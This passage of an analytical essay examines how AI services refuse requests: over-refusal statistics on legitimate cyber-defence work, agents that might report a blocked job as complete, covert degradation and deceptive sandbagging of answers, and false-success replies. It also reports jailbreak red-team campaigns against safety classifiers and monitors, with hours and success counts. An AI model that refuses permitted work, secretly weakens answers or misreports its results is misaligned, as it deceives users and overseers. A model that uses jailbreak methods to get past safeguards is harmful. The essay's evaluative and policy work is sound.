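Another approach is to find out who the user is. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals verify their identity on a website, and companies can apply for whole teams. The programme covers work such as malware analysis and penetration testing, in which a client hires someone to attack its systems and find weaknesses. Members are still monitored and can lose access if they frequently seek help with harmful actions.

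OpenAI has since split this access into narrower approvals. An approval for its Daybreak Blue programme applies only to a particular person or service, project, model and product, and Daybreak Red requires a separate approval. A stolen password is therefore less useful than if one approval covered everything.

Verified access reduces the harm of terse refusals by sparing some of the experts who would otherwise get them most often. It helps much less with people who need sensitive information only occasionally. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to open its biology programme to a small number of researchers from life science organisations. A pharmacist worried about a single prescription would not qualify, and would be unlikely to apply even if she did. Independent researchers may also lack an employer to vouch for them, and some people have good reasons not to give an identity document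 to an AI company or its contractor.

Attackers find it harder to get 20 verified identities than 20 email addresses, so verification strengthens every limit that counts failures by account. But a trusted account gives an attacker more capability than many ordinary ones, which makes it worth stealing or obtaining by fraud. OpenAI expects its vetting to be a significant obstacle but admits that a bad actor might still pass.

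### Testing in the open and repairing gaps

Public tests suggest how long a safeguard can last when people know it is blocking them. Anthropic ran two for its Constitutional Classifiers and reported both in early 2025. The first used invited testers and a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests. The second was a public demonstration of an improved version, which increased refusals in ordinary traffic by only about 0.4 percentage points. The table compares them with the later tests of GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor and of Fable 5.

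| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Constitutional Classifiers, public demonstration | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four people passed all eight levels |
| GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor | 1,375 hours | 6 complete and 14 partial universal jailbreaks |
| Fable 5's classifiers | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |

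Players in the public demonstration had to beat eight levels, so they learned at least whether they had beaten each one. Anthropic judged that one of the four winners had found a truly universal jailbreak. Players collectively spent about 925 hours for each person who finished, a respectable result for a safeguard that gave attackers at least yes-or-no feedback. Anthropic did not run the same test with a group that received less feedback, so the result doesn't show that the feedback was harmless.

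The OpenAI campaign averaged about 229 hours for each complete jailbreak, but the two averages aren't comparable because the companies used different tasks and OpenAI counted a jailbreak as complete if it worked on all six of its sample requests. Averages also hide large differences in skill. OpenAI noticed that its more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled ones spent longer and reported none. The UK AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours. A terse notice might therefore delay an amateur for weeks but an expert for only a few hours.

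OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex despite the six jailbreaks and said it would patch the gaps. In a second campaign, testers had spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous content that the monitor failed to flag, and found 132 examples. Such examples become test cases for the next version, which makes the same failures easier to catch. By February 2026 OpenAI had also opened a public bug bounty for misuse and safety risks, according to Digital Watch's *Codex growth prompts OpenAI to expand access*. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

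Fast repair can make a service worse for ordinary users. Fable 5's users got more false positives after Anthropic closed the gap that the Amazon researchers found, although the gap may have been small. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the technique had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known.

A new classifier applies to every account at once, so having many accounts doesn't protect an attacker from a repair. Keeping quiet protects him better, because a company can repair only the gaps it knows about. If he uses a jailbreak sparingly and never publishes it, it may keep working for a long time, unless the company's monitoring catches him.

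## What vague refusals cost honest users

A company that makes its refusals vaguer to hinder attackers makes them vaguer for everyone else too, and attackers may be a tiny minority of the people who see them. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of which are malicious. Its safeguard flags 95% of the malicious ones and, by mistake, 1% of the others:

- 0.95 × 100 = 95 malicious requests.
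- 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 honest requests.

Attackers therefore see 95 of the 10,094 notices, or about 1%, and honest users see about 105 for each one an attacker sees. On this count, withholding the reason is worthwhile only if hindering an attacker once does more than about 105 times as much good as giving an honest user the reason once. Even if the safeguard's false positive rate fell to 0.1%, honest users would get about 1,000 notices and attackers 95, or about 9% of the total.

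The attackers' share grows if they keep trying. In this table, honest traffic stays the same while each of the 100 attackers sends more requests.

| Tries per attacker | Notices to attackers | Notices to honest users | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 10 | 950 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 100 | 9,500 | 9,999 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 95,000 | 9,999 | 90% |

The bottom rows would require unusually persistent attackers. If every try had an independent 5% chance of success, attackers would need 20 tries on average, and fewer than one in a hundred would fail all of their first 100. Somebody who receives hundreds of notices is probably either running a program or looking for something that the safeguard catches almost every time.

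Even if 100 attackers each try 1,000 times, they are still far outnumbered by the perhaps 9,999 honest people who have seen one notice each. Nearly all first notices therefore go to honest users, so a service could explain an account's first block and give less detail after several. However, an attacker with many accounts would get a first explanation on each, and an honest toxicologist would use up her explanations in a morning.

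### Honest requests that resemble attacks

In practice, false positives fall heavily on people whose work resembles an attack, rather than evenly on honest users as in the example. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The competition permitted this work, so Campbell and colleagues treat every request as legitimate.

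The models nevertheless refused 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3. All three date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models refuse such work.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained any of 11 words common in hacking, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of other requests, a ratio of 2.72. Some of the gap may be due to the tasks, because students wrote the two groups of requests for different tasks, although Campbell and colleagues describe the groups as equivalent in meaning. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none of those about reading logs.

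The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, then had three people check 200 answers. Their published agreement figures imply that the software marked 100 of these as refusals, and that the reviewers agreed with only 65 of those but found five refusals it had missed. The software marked only 12.2% of the full set, so the sample must have contained a much higher share of marked answers. If the researchers drew equal numbers of marked and unmarked answers, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out over the full set, and the true refusal rate is still about 12%.

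*Defensive Refusal Bias* measures wrongful refusals but doesn't isolate the harm done by vague ones. It counts flat refusals, refusals with an explanation and watered-down answers together, and doesn't compare how students fared after each. Campbell and colleagues also describe comparing teams' refusal rates with their competition scores but report no result, so it is unclear how much the refusals hurt the teams' defence.

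One of their findings does bear on vague refusals. A student who reads "I can't help with that" has to guess what to change, and she might naturally explain that she has permission. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission or the competition, compared with 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed these mentions and sent the requests again, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect that models associate such claims with attackers who lie about their authority. An honest user who added this explanation would thus have made a second refusal more likely, at least with these models. An explanation from the model would have helped her only if it described the model's behaviour accurately, since advice to give more context would have led her to make the same mistake.

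Campbell and colleagues worry most about autonomous agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks without a person at each step. They argue that an agent refused while responding to a break-in might fail silently and report the job as complete. They did not test agents, but their argument is a reason to at least announce the block. A developer can program an agent to call a human when it receives an error code, whereas an agent that receives an answer weakened without notice may carry on.

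### What a reason changes for the reader

Researchers studying reactions to refusals have mostly asked people to rate different wordings. In an early example, *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) tested ways of declining requests that a model could not or was not allowed to fulfil. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, people in that study often found brief denials more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant, than replies that informed or redirected them.

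In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States each put eight prepared questions to simulated chatbots. The questions seemed innocent, such as how vaccines work. Before each question, participants read a motive to imagine having, which was benign for half the questions and malicious for the other half. Each participant received four full answers and four weaker replies, each of a different type, and rated every reply immediately on scales from 1 to 7. The averages below are derived from the paper's regression estimates.

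| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Refusal with an offer of related, safer information | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Deliberately vague answer, with no sign of a refusal | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |

Giving a reason made a refusal seem much more open but raised satisfaction only slightly. A flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with a full answer, and adding a reason restored 0.77 of those points, less than a quarter. The gain was almost the same, 0.78 points, when participants imagined a benign motive. Most of the dissatisfaction came from not getting the answer, so a company would help honest users more by mistakenly refusing fewer of them than by explaining those refusals better.

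These reasons were also fairly general. In one of the paper's model examples, the AI declines because the information "could potentially enable harmful activities", which is closer to a category than a specific reason and would tell an attacker almost nothing useful. A service might therefore get much of this improvement in ratings without revealing where its safeguard's limit lies. However, because the participants had no real task to finish, they could say how a reason made them feel but not whether it helped them get an answer on the next try.

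In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined the effects of repeated refusals. Their 599 participants, also in the United States, each read replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. One group got only answers, half of them false. In the other groups, the system declined either two or four of the questions, with or without a reason. The reason was a single clause saying that the system had found too little information or conflicting information.

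When there were two refusals, a clause giving a short reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When there were four, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. If this applies to safeguards, a short reason would do least to satisfy the security researchers and toxicologists who run into refusals most often.

That inference is shaky for two reasons. The system in this experiment declined because it lacked knowledge, so users had no mistaken suspicion to resent. Readers also can't do anything with the information that sources conflict. A reason that helped them fix their questions might be as useful the tenth time as the first. Neither experiment tested that kind of reason, which security-minded companies are most reluctant to give.

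### Reddit users after a removal

Most evidence on what people do after an explanation comes not from AI services but from the discussion site Reddit, where volunteer moderators and their bots remove posts that break a community's rules. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to link removal explanations with users' later behaviour. Offering explanations reduced the odds that moderators would remove a user's future posts. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for an AI service that would have to generate its explanations automatically.

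The study used records of ordinary moderation rather than an experiment. If moderators tended to explain removals to users who seemed well-meaning, some of those users would have improved even without an explanation.

In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. Of these users, 37% did not understand why, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Those who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

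People seem to learn less from explanations addressed to someone else than from explanations addressed to them. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) compared users who had commented in a thread containing a public removal explanation with similar users who had not. The bystanders posted more afterwards, but the quality of their posts did not improve significantly. This result is only suggestive, because users who commented in a thread may not have read the explanation. If AI users behave similarly, a published list of what a service blocks won't fully replace telling users why their own requests were refused.

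The Reddit results are hard to apply to AI safeguards mainly because a user whose posts are removed less often may have learned either to follow the rules or to evade the moderators. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier research did not settle which. Its own analysis of 11.8 million Reddit moderation events doesn't settle it either, because it counts users as compliant if they neither post much less nor keep having posts removed. Users who successfully evade the moderators would also fit that definition.

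*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) tested a Reddit feature that warns people before they submit a post that breaks a rule, and its results hint at evasion. Users who had the feature began 5.7% fewer posts than a control group. Their posts were more likely to stay up overall, but the share of submitted posts that human moderators removed was 17.7% higher in relative terms. The paper conjectures that the warning led some people to give up on a forbidden post and others to reword it just enough to pass the automatic filter, leaving human moderators to remove it.

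This is close to what companies fear will happen if they give a specific reason for a refusal. But the trial did not record anyone's intentions, and honest users would produce the same figures if they corrected the fault named in the warning but broke another rule that only a human would notice. Reddit also had human moderators to catch what the filter missed, whereas an AI service usually answers within seconds, before anyone has checked.

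### Five separate losses

A vague or hidden refusal can harm an honest user in several ways, and some of these harms take more disclosure to fix than others.

| Loss | Least disclosure that could prevent it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing how to rephrase | The specific reason | Confusion measured on Reddit; success on a second try not measured |
| Not seeking help elsewhere | A uniform refusal | Argued |
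| Blaming oneself | Notice that a safeguard acted | Argued |
| Being unable to report an error | Notice that a safeguard acted | Argued, with some support from interviews |
| Trusting a weakened answer | A uniform refusal | Measured indirectly |

Only preventing the loss in the first row requires telling the user the specific reason for a refusal. A company could prevent most of the other losses by announcing every block and offering a way to report mistakes, without describing its safeguard. Covert degradation can cause all five losses at once.

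Better evidence would also help most with the loss in the first row. An experiment could give honest people real tasks, block some of their requests by mistake, and vary only what the refusal discloses. It would measure how long they take to get a correct answer, or whether they get one at all. With a similar test of attackers, researchers could compare the effects on both groups in comparable units. None of the user studies above did this.

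Nobody in these studies had to decide, as the pharmacist would, whether to ring a poisons centre instead. Zheng and colleagues did ask people how likely they were to use the chatbot again, and the average was about 2.5 out of 7 after a flat refusal and 4.3 after a deliberately vague answer. That helps the company, but somebody who urgently needs the right dose would be safer leaving the chatbot and looking for help elsewhere.

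Users may blame themselves for a vague refusal, but there is almost no research on this. A programmer who gets poor code may assume he described the problem badly and spend an hour rewriting his request, when a filter was the cause. The risk may be greater for people in distress. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites a 2026 study of mental health support which found that a refusal can be part of a relationship and not just a single safety event, so a person might well take it as a rejection. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, participants reported feeling somewhat more bothered, hurt or distressed by a flat refusal (3.46 out of 7) than by an explained one (3.08), but the survey had no question about whom they blamed.

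A user can report a mistaken block without knowing the reason for it, as long as she knows it happened and has somewhere to send the report. These reports also help the company. If 2% of the honest users refused in the opening example complained, the company would get about 200 false positives to study for every million requests, but it would get almost none if it hid the blocks. Researchers who objected to Fable 5's hidden safeguard had a related complaint, that they could not tell whether a poor answer was due to the safeguard or to the model's own limits.

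Users need more information to contest a decision than to learn that it was made. Ma and Kou (2023) interviewed 28 YouTube creators about moderation for *Defaulting to boilerplate answers, they didn't engage in a genuine conversation*, and the title roughly summarizes the complaint. Even telling users which category of rule they broke may not be enough. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a thread on the support forum of the discussion software Discourse, one participant wanted the label "inappropriate" broken down further, because a user who thinks her post is fine will only ask what was inappropriate about it.

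In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng and colleagues tested vague answers designed to look cooperative while leaving out the useful part, which amounts to covert degradation. Participants rated these answers slightly higher for transparency than refusals that openly gave a reason (4.41 against 4.25). They judged that the vague answers complied less with the request than full answers did, but apparently didn't think the chatbot was withholding the missing detail.

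Zheng and colleagues recommend this kind of answer as a design approach because people preferred it to every form of refusal. The ratings are weak support because participants judged each answer immediately and never had to use it. They had no chance to find out that a vague answer was inadequate. The pharmacist would discover what was missing only when she tried to act on the reply, if at all.

In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people preferred even false answers to refusals, by roughly a point and a half on the five-point scale. They had some idea which answers were false, rating them about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones. The paper also cites research in which an AI-simulated person made up answers to 52% of questions that had no answer, and users accepted more than half of those made-up answers. A weakened answer isn't necessarily false, so these results only show that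 people may like an answer more than it deserves.

A company that tuned its refusals to users' ratings would therefore gradually come to hide them. At present, part of the training process discourages this. Zheng and colleagues also tested six reward models, which are programs that score a model's replies during training, and found that they often ranked the deliberately vague answer at the bottom.

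### Whether explanations annoy or accuse

Apart from hindering attackers, companies could keep refusals short because people dislike being lectured. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, analysed how chatbots decline "unsafe" requests and found that they tend to apologise and then raise the moral stakes. A pharmacist who asks about a lethal dose and gets a paragraph on the sanctity of life might reasonably prefer "Sorry, I can't help with that." However, Zappavigna did not study how readers reacted to the refusals.

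Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment found explained refusals less distressing than flat ones and rated them as more ethically appropriate, at about 4.5 out of 7 against 3.6. On average, explanations did not make them feel more accused. Nahar and colleagues looked for people who might not want an explanation by measuring how much each participant disliked uncertainty. Reasons raised overall satisfaction among participants with an average or strong dislike of uncertainty, and made no detectable difference among those most at ease with it.

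Neither experiment varied the length of the explanation, so neither rules out that long ones annoy people. Zhou and colleagues' Reddit data give the objection some support. Elaborate explanations were associated with less resistance after routine removals, such as for formatting mistakes, but could backfire after serious violations. Only 33 of the 480 combinations of wording and circumstances they tested remained significant after statistical correction, and moderators may write at greater length to users who are already causing trouble. Still, a refusal about poisons or malware is more like a removal for a serious violation than one for a formatting mistake.

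At most, this supports shorter and less moralising explanations. It would have helped the pharmacist to be told that her question asks for a fatal amount and mentions no patient. That explanation takes a couple of seconds to read and describes the question without judging her. It would be easy to test whether people find such an explanation less insulting than a lecture or a flat refusal.

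## Whether a service may hide that it filtered at all

Surveys and error rates can show how hidden filtering harms users, but they can't settle whether a company may weaken a user's answer and let her believe it is the best the system can do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that let a model refuse without giving its reasons but, with some exceptions, don't let it present a weakened answer as its best.

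### What the developers' own rules allow

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The October 27, 2025 version tells a model that cannot answer in full to "briefly explain why" and then give whatever safe help it can (OpenAI, 2025). If the user has stated an illegal purpose, the model should simply refuse. These are guidelines, the weakest kind of rule in the document, and the context of a conversation can override them.

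The rule against lying is harder to override. It covers lies of omission, which OpenAI describes as "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Covert degradation fits that description closely. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. A good answer
2. A refusal
3. A lie of omission
4. A lie of commission, which is an outright false statement
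5. Revealing confidential information

By this ranking, even the tersest open refusal is better than covert degradation, and covert degradation is better than a false-success reply.

The ranking also permits some lies, because under it, lying is better than revealing a secret. OpenAI's reasoning resembles premise 5 of the security argument. A refusal reveals only one bit of information, but a determined person can rebuild a secret from many refusals, much as an attacker could find the router's PIN one half at a time. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user describes a procedure and wants the model to confirm that the procedure produces a chemical weapon. A refusal would confirm this, so the model should reply that it knows of no such use. OpenAI calls this a lie of omission, but the reply is a false statement if the model recognises the procedure.

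In that example, refusing would give away the dangerous information itself. Covert degradation usually protects only the location of the safeguard's limit, which is less sensitive. If a service openly refuses to help design an AI chip, nobody learns from the refusal how to design one. The exception is therefore a poor precedent for hiding filters in general.

Explicit instructions can also override the rule against lying. In another example, a developer has told a chatbot not to reveal which model it runs on, and OpenAI approves of the bot's reply that it isn't sure. A company could probably also tell a model not to disclose that answers in its app are weakened, although OpenAI warns that misleading people with a model's output may break its usage policies. OpenAI promises more for its own products, such as ChatGPT. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it commits to never using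 its own instructions to the model to compromise objectivity or related principles in those products.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a later update to the Model Spec, dated August 18, 2026, which added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes list no change to the rules on refusing or lying.

Anthropic sets a simpler rule in its constitution, which describes the values and conduct it wants from Claude. The blogger thezvi quotes the relevant passages in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude "does not need to share its reasons" for declining a task, but it should be "transparent about the fact that it isn't helping". It should not give "a lower-quality response while implying that this is the best it can do", which Anthropic calls deceptive sandbagging. Anthropic also writes that its more specific guidelines for Claude, on subjects such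 as cybersecurity and jailbreaks, should never conflict with the constitution. An internal guideline to weaken answers secretly would conflict with it.

Both companies' rules apply to the model, not to the company's external filters. OpenAI says the Model Spec "describes the model, not the entire product", and it lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the other layers. Anthropic's rule likewise concerns what Claude does. The rules therefore don't cover a safeguard like Fable 5's hidden one. If Anthropic changed a request before the model read it, Claude could follow the constitution by trying its best, and the user would still get work that Anthropic had deliberately made worse. Claude might well answer no if the user asked whether it was holding back.

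This gap is hard to defend because the user is equally mistaken about her answer whether the model or a filter weakened it, and the same company is responsible for both.

### Shadow bans and the exemption for spam

Online forum moderators hid their actions from users long before AI companies did. Under a shadow ban, a user can still post and see her own posts, but nobody else can see them. This works against spammers because a spammer who doesn't notice the ban keeps posting advertisements from the same account instead of opening a new one.

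The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lists shadow banning among the restrictions that users should normally be told about. Article 17, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires a hosting service to send users a statement of reasons when it removes, hides or demotes something they posted because it is illegal or against the rules. The same duty applies when the service cuts off their payments or account. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, whether software was involved and how to contest it. The duty takes effect no later than the day the restriction starts.

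The duty doesn't apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content". The preamble describes this as content that people spread by manipulating a service, for example with bots or fake accounts.

The exemption makes sense for spam. Spam is automated, so the only person likely to read a notice is someone looking for a way around the filter. It also comes in bulk, so the service can judge from thousands of similar posts rather than one. Mistakes do little harm, because a shop whose advertisement is wrongly removed loses some customers, but nobody is injured by relying on an advertisement that never appeared.

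Some misuse of AI resembles spam. A company that sends millions of questions through thousands of fake accounts to train a competing model on the answers is deceptive, high-volume and commercial. The pharmacist's question is none of these. She types it once, by hand, and a bad answer may harm a patient. The poisoner's question is also very different from spam, because a good answer may help him harm someone.

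Most safeguards decide what to block based on the content of a request, whereas the European exemption also depends on volume and deception. An equivalent exemption for AI would let a service hide filtering from accounts that behave like bots, whatever they ask about, but not from someone who asks a single question that sounds dangerous. Hiding it from bot-like accounts would also mislead the fewest honest people, because attackers who try hundreds of times set off a much larger share of the blocks on those accounts.

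A shadow ban also harms its target less than covert degradation does. The banned user wrongly believes that other people can see her post, but the post itself is unchanged. Someone who gets a covertly weakened answer has a worse answer to act on.

Article 17 is only a comparison here, because it was written for services that host users' posts and does not clearly cover a refusal to generate an answer.

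### The case for hiding the filter

Defenders of covert degradation can argue, as Anthropic did, that a hidden filter can be narrower and so affect fewer honest users. Someone who didn't know whether either filter would flag her might sensibly choose the hidden one, unless she thought being misled was far worse than being openly blocked.

This is a good argument, but nobody has asked the pharmacist what she would prefer. She would probably choose to be told about the filtering, while someone writing a pub quiz might not care. The company can't easily let each user decide, because attackers would all choose the visible version. Hiding a filter is also not the only way to spare honest users, since Anthropic made its visible safeguards much narrower within three months of launching Fable 5.

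Hiding the filtering may also make attackers stop early. Someone who thinks he has what he wants has no reason to try again or go to another service, as he might after an open refusal. The experiments with ProAct support this only for false-success replies to programs that don't account for deception, not for covert degradation. False successes can also be dangerous, because someone who follows a fake poison recipe may still produce something that injures him or his neighbours.

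The most serious argument for hiding a block is that it might prevent mass deaths. Suppose an attack would kill a million people, and hiding blocks instead of announcing them lowers the yearly chance of that attack by one in a million. That saves one life a year on average. If the filter also secretly weakens 100,000 answers to honest users each year, hiding blocks causes more deaths than it prevents if more than one of those answers leads to a death. Hiding them would be much easier to justify if it had a larger effect on attackers.

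The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and no experiment has measured the real one. It is easy to overestimate because most of a safeguard's benefit comes from blocking the answer, not hiding the block. An open refusal withholds a pathogen recipe completely, while a weakened answer may reveal part of it. The severity of the harm is therefore a much clearer reason for strict blocking than for secrecy, which helps only to the extent that it makes later attempts less successful.

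Defenders can also point out that very few people are affected. Anthropic estimated 0.03% of traffic for Fable 5. But on a service handling a billion requests a day, that share would still be 300,000 weakened answers daily.

### The case against

Attackers can check whether an answer works, which honest users rarely do. Hiding the filtering probably hinders attackers most in fields where answers are very hard to check. Someone who asks how to grow a pathogen, for example, may need a laboratory and several months to discover that the instructions don't work. But an honest biologist who gets a subtly bad protocol needs just as much time and equipment to find the mistake.

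Hidden errors also go unreported. If the company reviewed stored requests, it would catch some obvious mistakes, such as a flagged question about protein in the diet, but not the pharmacist's case, because a poisoner might have typed the same words. Only she can explain who she is. Without her report, the company would underestimate its error rate, and nobody outside could correct the estimate.

The most basic objection to hiding the filtering is that it deceives people. A uniform refusal withholds information from the user, but it doesn't make her believe anything false. Covert degradation works only if she believes she got a normal answer. Better design couldn't remove this false belief, because without it the filter would be visible.

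Most people think it is permissible to lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, and defenders of hidden filtering can fairly say that deceiving a would-be poisoner is no worse. But a filter can't distinguish attackers from honest users. If attackers get only 1% of the blocks, a company that replaces every block with a lie deceives 99 honest people for each attacker. That needs a much stronger justification than lying to a known murderer, especially if the company could simply decline to answer.

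Permission to hide safety filters could also cover filters with other purposes. A company might secretly give worse answers to competitors, or to customers who use more computing power than they pay for. Outsiders would see no sign of the filter in any of these cases. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for the company as a goal, but that rule doesn't cover a filter outside the model, which could serve any purpose its owner chose. Defenders of the permission could limit it to a few subjects, such as biological weapons. That limit would be sensible if somebody outside the company could check that the company followed it.

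### Whether announcing the policy in advance is enough

Anthropic disclosed Fable 5's hidden safeguard in its system card, so one could argue that it deceived nobody. Patients in a drug trial agree to receive either a drug or a placebo without knowing which, and we don't usually say that the doctors have wronged them.

AI users lack protections that patients in a trial have. Each patient agrees personally after someone has explained the arrangement. She can leave, an ethics committee supervises the trial, and she can usually learn afterwards what she took. Anthropic's disclosure was a paragraph in a long, technical system card, and someone who uses a model through another company's app may not know whose system card to read.

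A user who has read the policy still can't tell whether it applies to the answer in front of her. Suppose that a safeguard weakens 0.03% of answers, that every weakened answer is poor, and that 5% of the others are poor anyway. If she gets a poor answer, the chance that the safeguard caused it is

0.0003 / (0.0003 + 0.9997 × 0.05) ≈ 0.6%.

She would reasonably conclude that the model had done its best. Now take a developer at a rival AI company, where the safeguard weakens 30% of answers. For him the same calculation gives

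0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 90%.

So the announcement does roughly the opposite of what the company wants. It barely helps an ordinary user flagged by mistake, and it gives the filter's main targets good reason to suspect every poor answer.

Publication does let other people object, as the critics of Fable 5's safeguard did. OpenAI similarly argues that publishing its intended model behaviour in the Model Spec helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". But people have to notice the behaviour first, and a hidden filter prevents that.

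Even this benefit lasts only as long as the published policy is complete. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that a full specification means little unless the company promises to keep publishing it in full, because the company could later keep the real one secret without breaking any commitment. The same applies to system cards, since disclosing one hidden filter does not commit a company to disclosing the next.

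### Necessity and proportionality

European courts often test a restriction on people's rights by asking whether it has a legitimate aim, whether it actually advances that aim, whether a less restrictive measure would work as well, and whether its harm is proportionate to its benefit. Preventing serious misuse is clearly a legitimate aim, so the other three questions are the ones that matter here. A service that gives the specific reason for a refusal withholds nothing and so has nothing to justify to the user, although it may be helping attackers.

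| What the service does | Does it hinder attackers? | Would something gentler do as well? | Is the harm in proportion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the category but no specific reason | Probably, if they can easily change what the filter reacts to | Perhaps explaining only an account's first block | Often, since the user knows roughly why she was blocked |
| Gives a bare notice | Hardly more, where developers can look up the category | Giving the category | Only where the category itself is sensitive |
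| Gives a uniform refusal | Doubtful, since outsiders can often detect a filter anyway | A bare notice | Tolerable, since she can still look elsewhere |
| Covertly degrades the answer | Possibly, but nobody has measured it | A visible block with a limit on failed tries | Not for ordinary users |
| Sends a false-success reply | Yes, if they don't expect one | Filtering answers, which worked about as well in the ProAct experiment | Not if an honest reader might act on it |

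The table gives strong reasons against covert degradation as a general policy, but it may still be justified in some cases. The strongest case is a large network of fake accounts, where the company has evidence from the accounts' behaviour, not just a single request, and has already seen blocked accounts return under new names. The company would also need to be confident that nobody could be hurt by relying on the weakened answers, and to let an outsider review the decision. These demanding conditions exclude the original version of Fable 5's safeguard, which judged requests by their subject.

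False-success replies need even stricter conditions, because a company can't be sure that no nurse will read a convincing fake answer, and acting on it could kill a patient.

OpenAI's chemical weapon example is harder to judge, because there is an honest alternative but it would mean refusing harmless requests too. Governments sometimes "neither confirm nor deny" a claim, whether it is true or false, so that the reply gives nothing away. A model could likewise refuse every request to identify a chemical procedure. The Model Spec uses this method for confidential instructions. In one example, a user asks whether the model's instructions contain a certain word. They do, but the model declines to answer, as it would if they didn't.

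With chemistry, this would mean refusing many students. If the model received 1,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one, it would refuse all 1,000 to avoid telling one lie. That seems a serious drawback, and it is the best argument for OpenAI's exception.

But the lie could also endanger an innocent user. A laboratory technician may find an unlabelled procedure in a former colleague's notebook and ask what it makes. In OpenAI's example, the model replies that it isn't aware of any application and that the procedure sounds like some kind of industrial synthesis. The technician could conclude that a potentially lethal procedure is safe. A reply that declined to identify the procedure but warned her not to try it would protect her better. If the model gave the same warning about every unidentified procedure, the warning would reveal nothing to an attacker, and the model could still discuss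 ordinary chemistry with students who named the substance they wanted to make.

### Designs between silence and a full explanation

A company has several options between deceiving users and telling everyone exactly how to rephrase, and it could combine them.

| Design | What the pharmacist gets | What an attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Notice without reasons | She knows at once to ask elsewhere | A yes or no |
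| Notice with a reference code | She can also appeal, though probably too late for this patient | A yes or no, if the code is random |
| Notice now, reasons later | She can also phrase the next question better | Hints that arrive slowly |
| Fuller reasons for verified users | An immediate explanation, if her hospital has registered | Nothing extra, unless he gets into a verified account |
| Outside audit | Nothing directly, but perhaps fewer mistakes in future | Nothing |

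Under Anthropic's rule, Claude should be open about when it isn't helping but need not say why. A notice without reasons therefore satisfies the rule, and a service must give at least that much to avoid deceiving anyone.

A reference code lets a reviewer look up the request and the filter's decision when a user quotes it. The code has to be random and different each time. If every refusal for the same cause carried the same code, an attacker could group his refused requests by cause, and the company would have accidentally disclosed the category.

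Appeals also need people to read them. In the earlier example, about 200 honest users complained for every million requests. At five minutes each, that is 17 hours of work. A service with 100 million requests a day would need more than 200 full-time reviewers, or about 20 if it cut its false positive rate from 1% to 0.1%. Software could handle part of this, but sending an appeal straight back to the classifier doesn't give the user much of a review. The company also has to store the request until someone has reviewed it, which some customers' contracts don't allow.

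Delaying the reasons is probably a good compromise for security. In the example of a filter with ten features, an attacker needed three reasons to learn the whole list. If each reason came a day late, he would need three days, while ten yes-or-no tries would take him a few minutes, so he would have little use for the reasons. Late reasons could still save him work against a filter that reacts to complicated combinations of features, unless the company had changed the filter in the meantime.

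The delay hurts users more when their work is urgent. A programmer on a six-month project may be happy with an explanation tomorrow, but the pharmacist needs one before she hands over the medicine. A host covered by Article 17 also couldn't delay its reasons this way, because its duty to explain starts no later than the restriction.

Companies already treat verified users differently. On August 7, OpenAI announced two Daybreak tiers that determine which models approved defenders can use (*Changelog*, 2026). A company could also vary its explanations, showing a verified security engineer the specific reason for a refusal and an anonymous user only a category.

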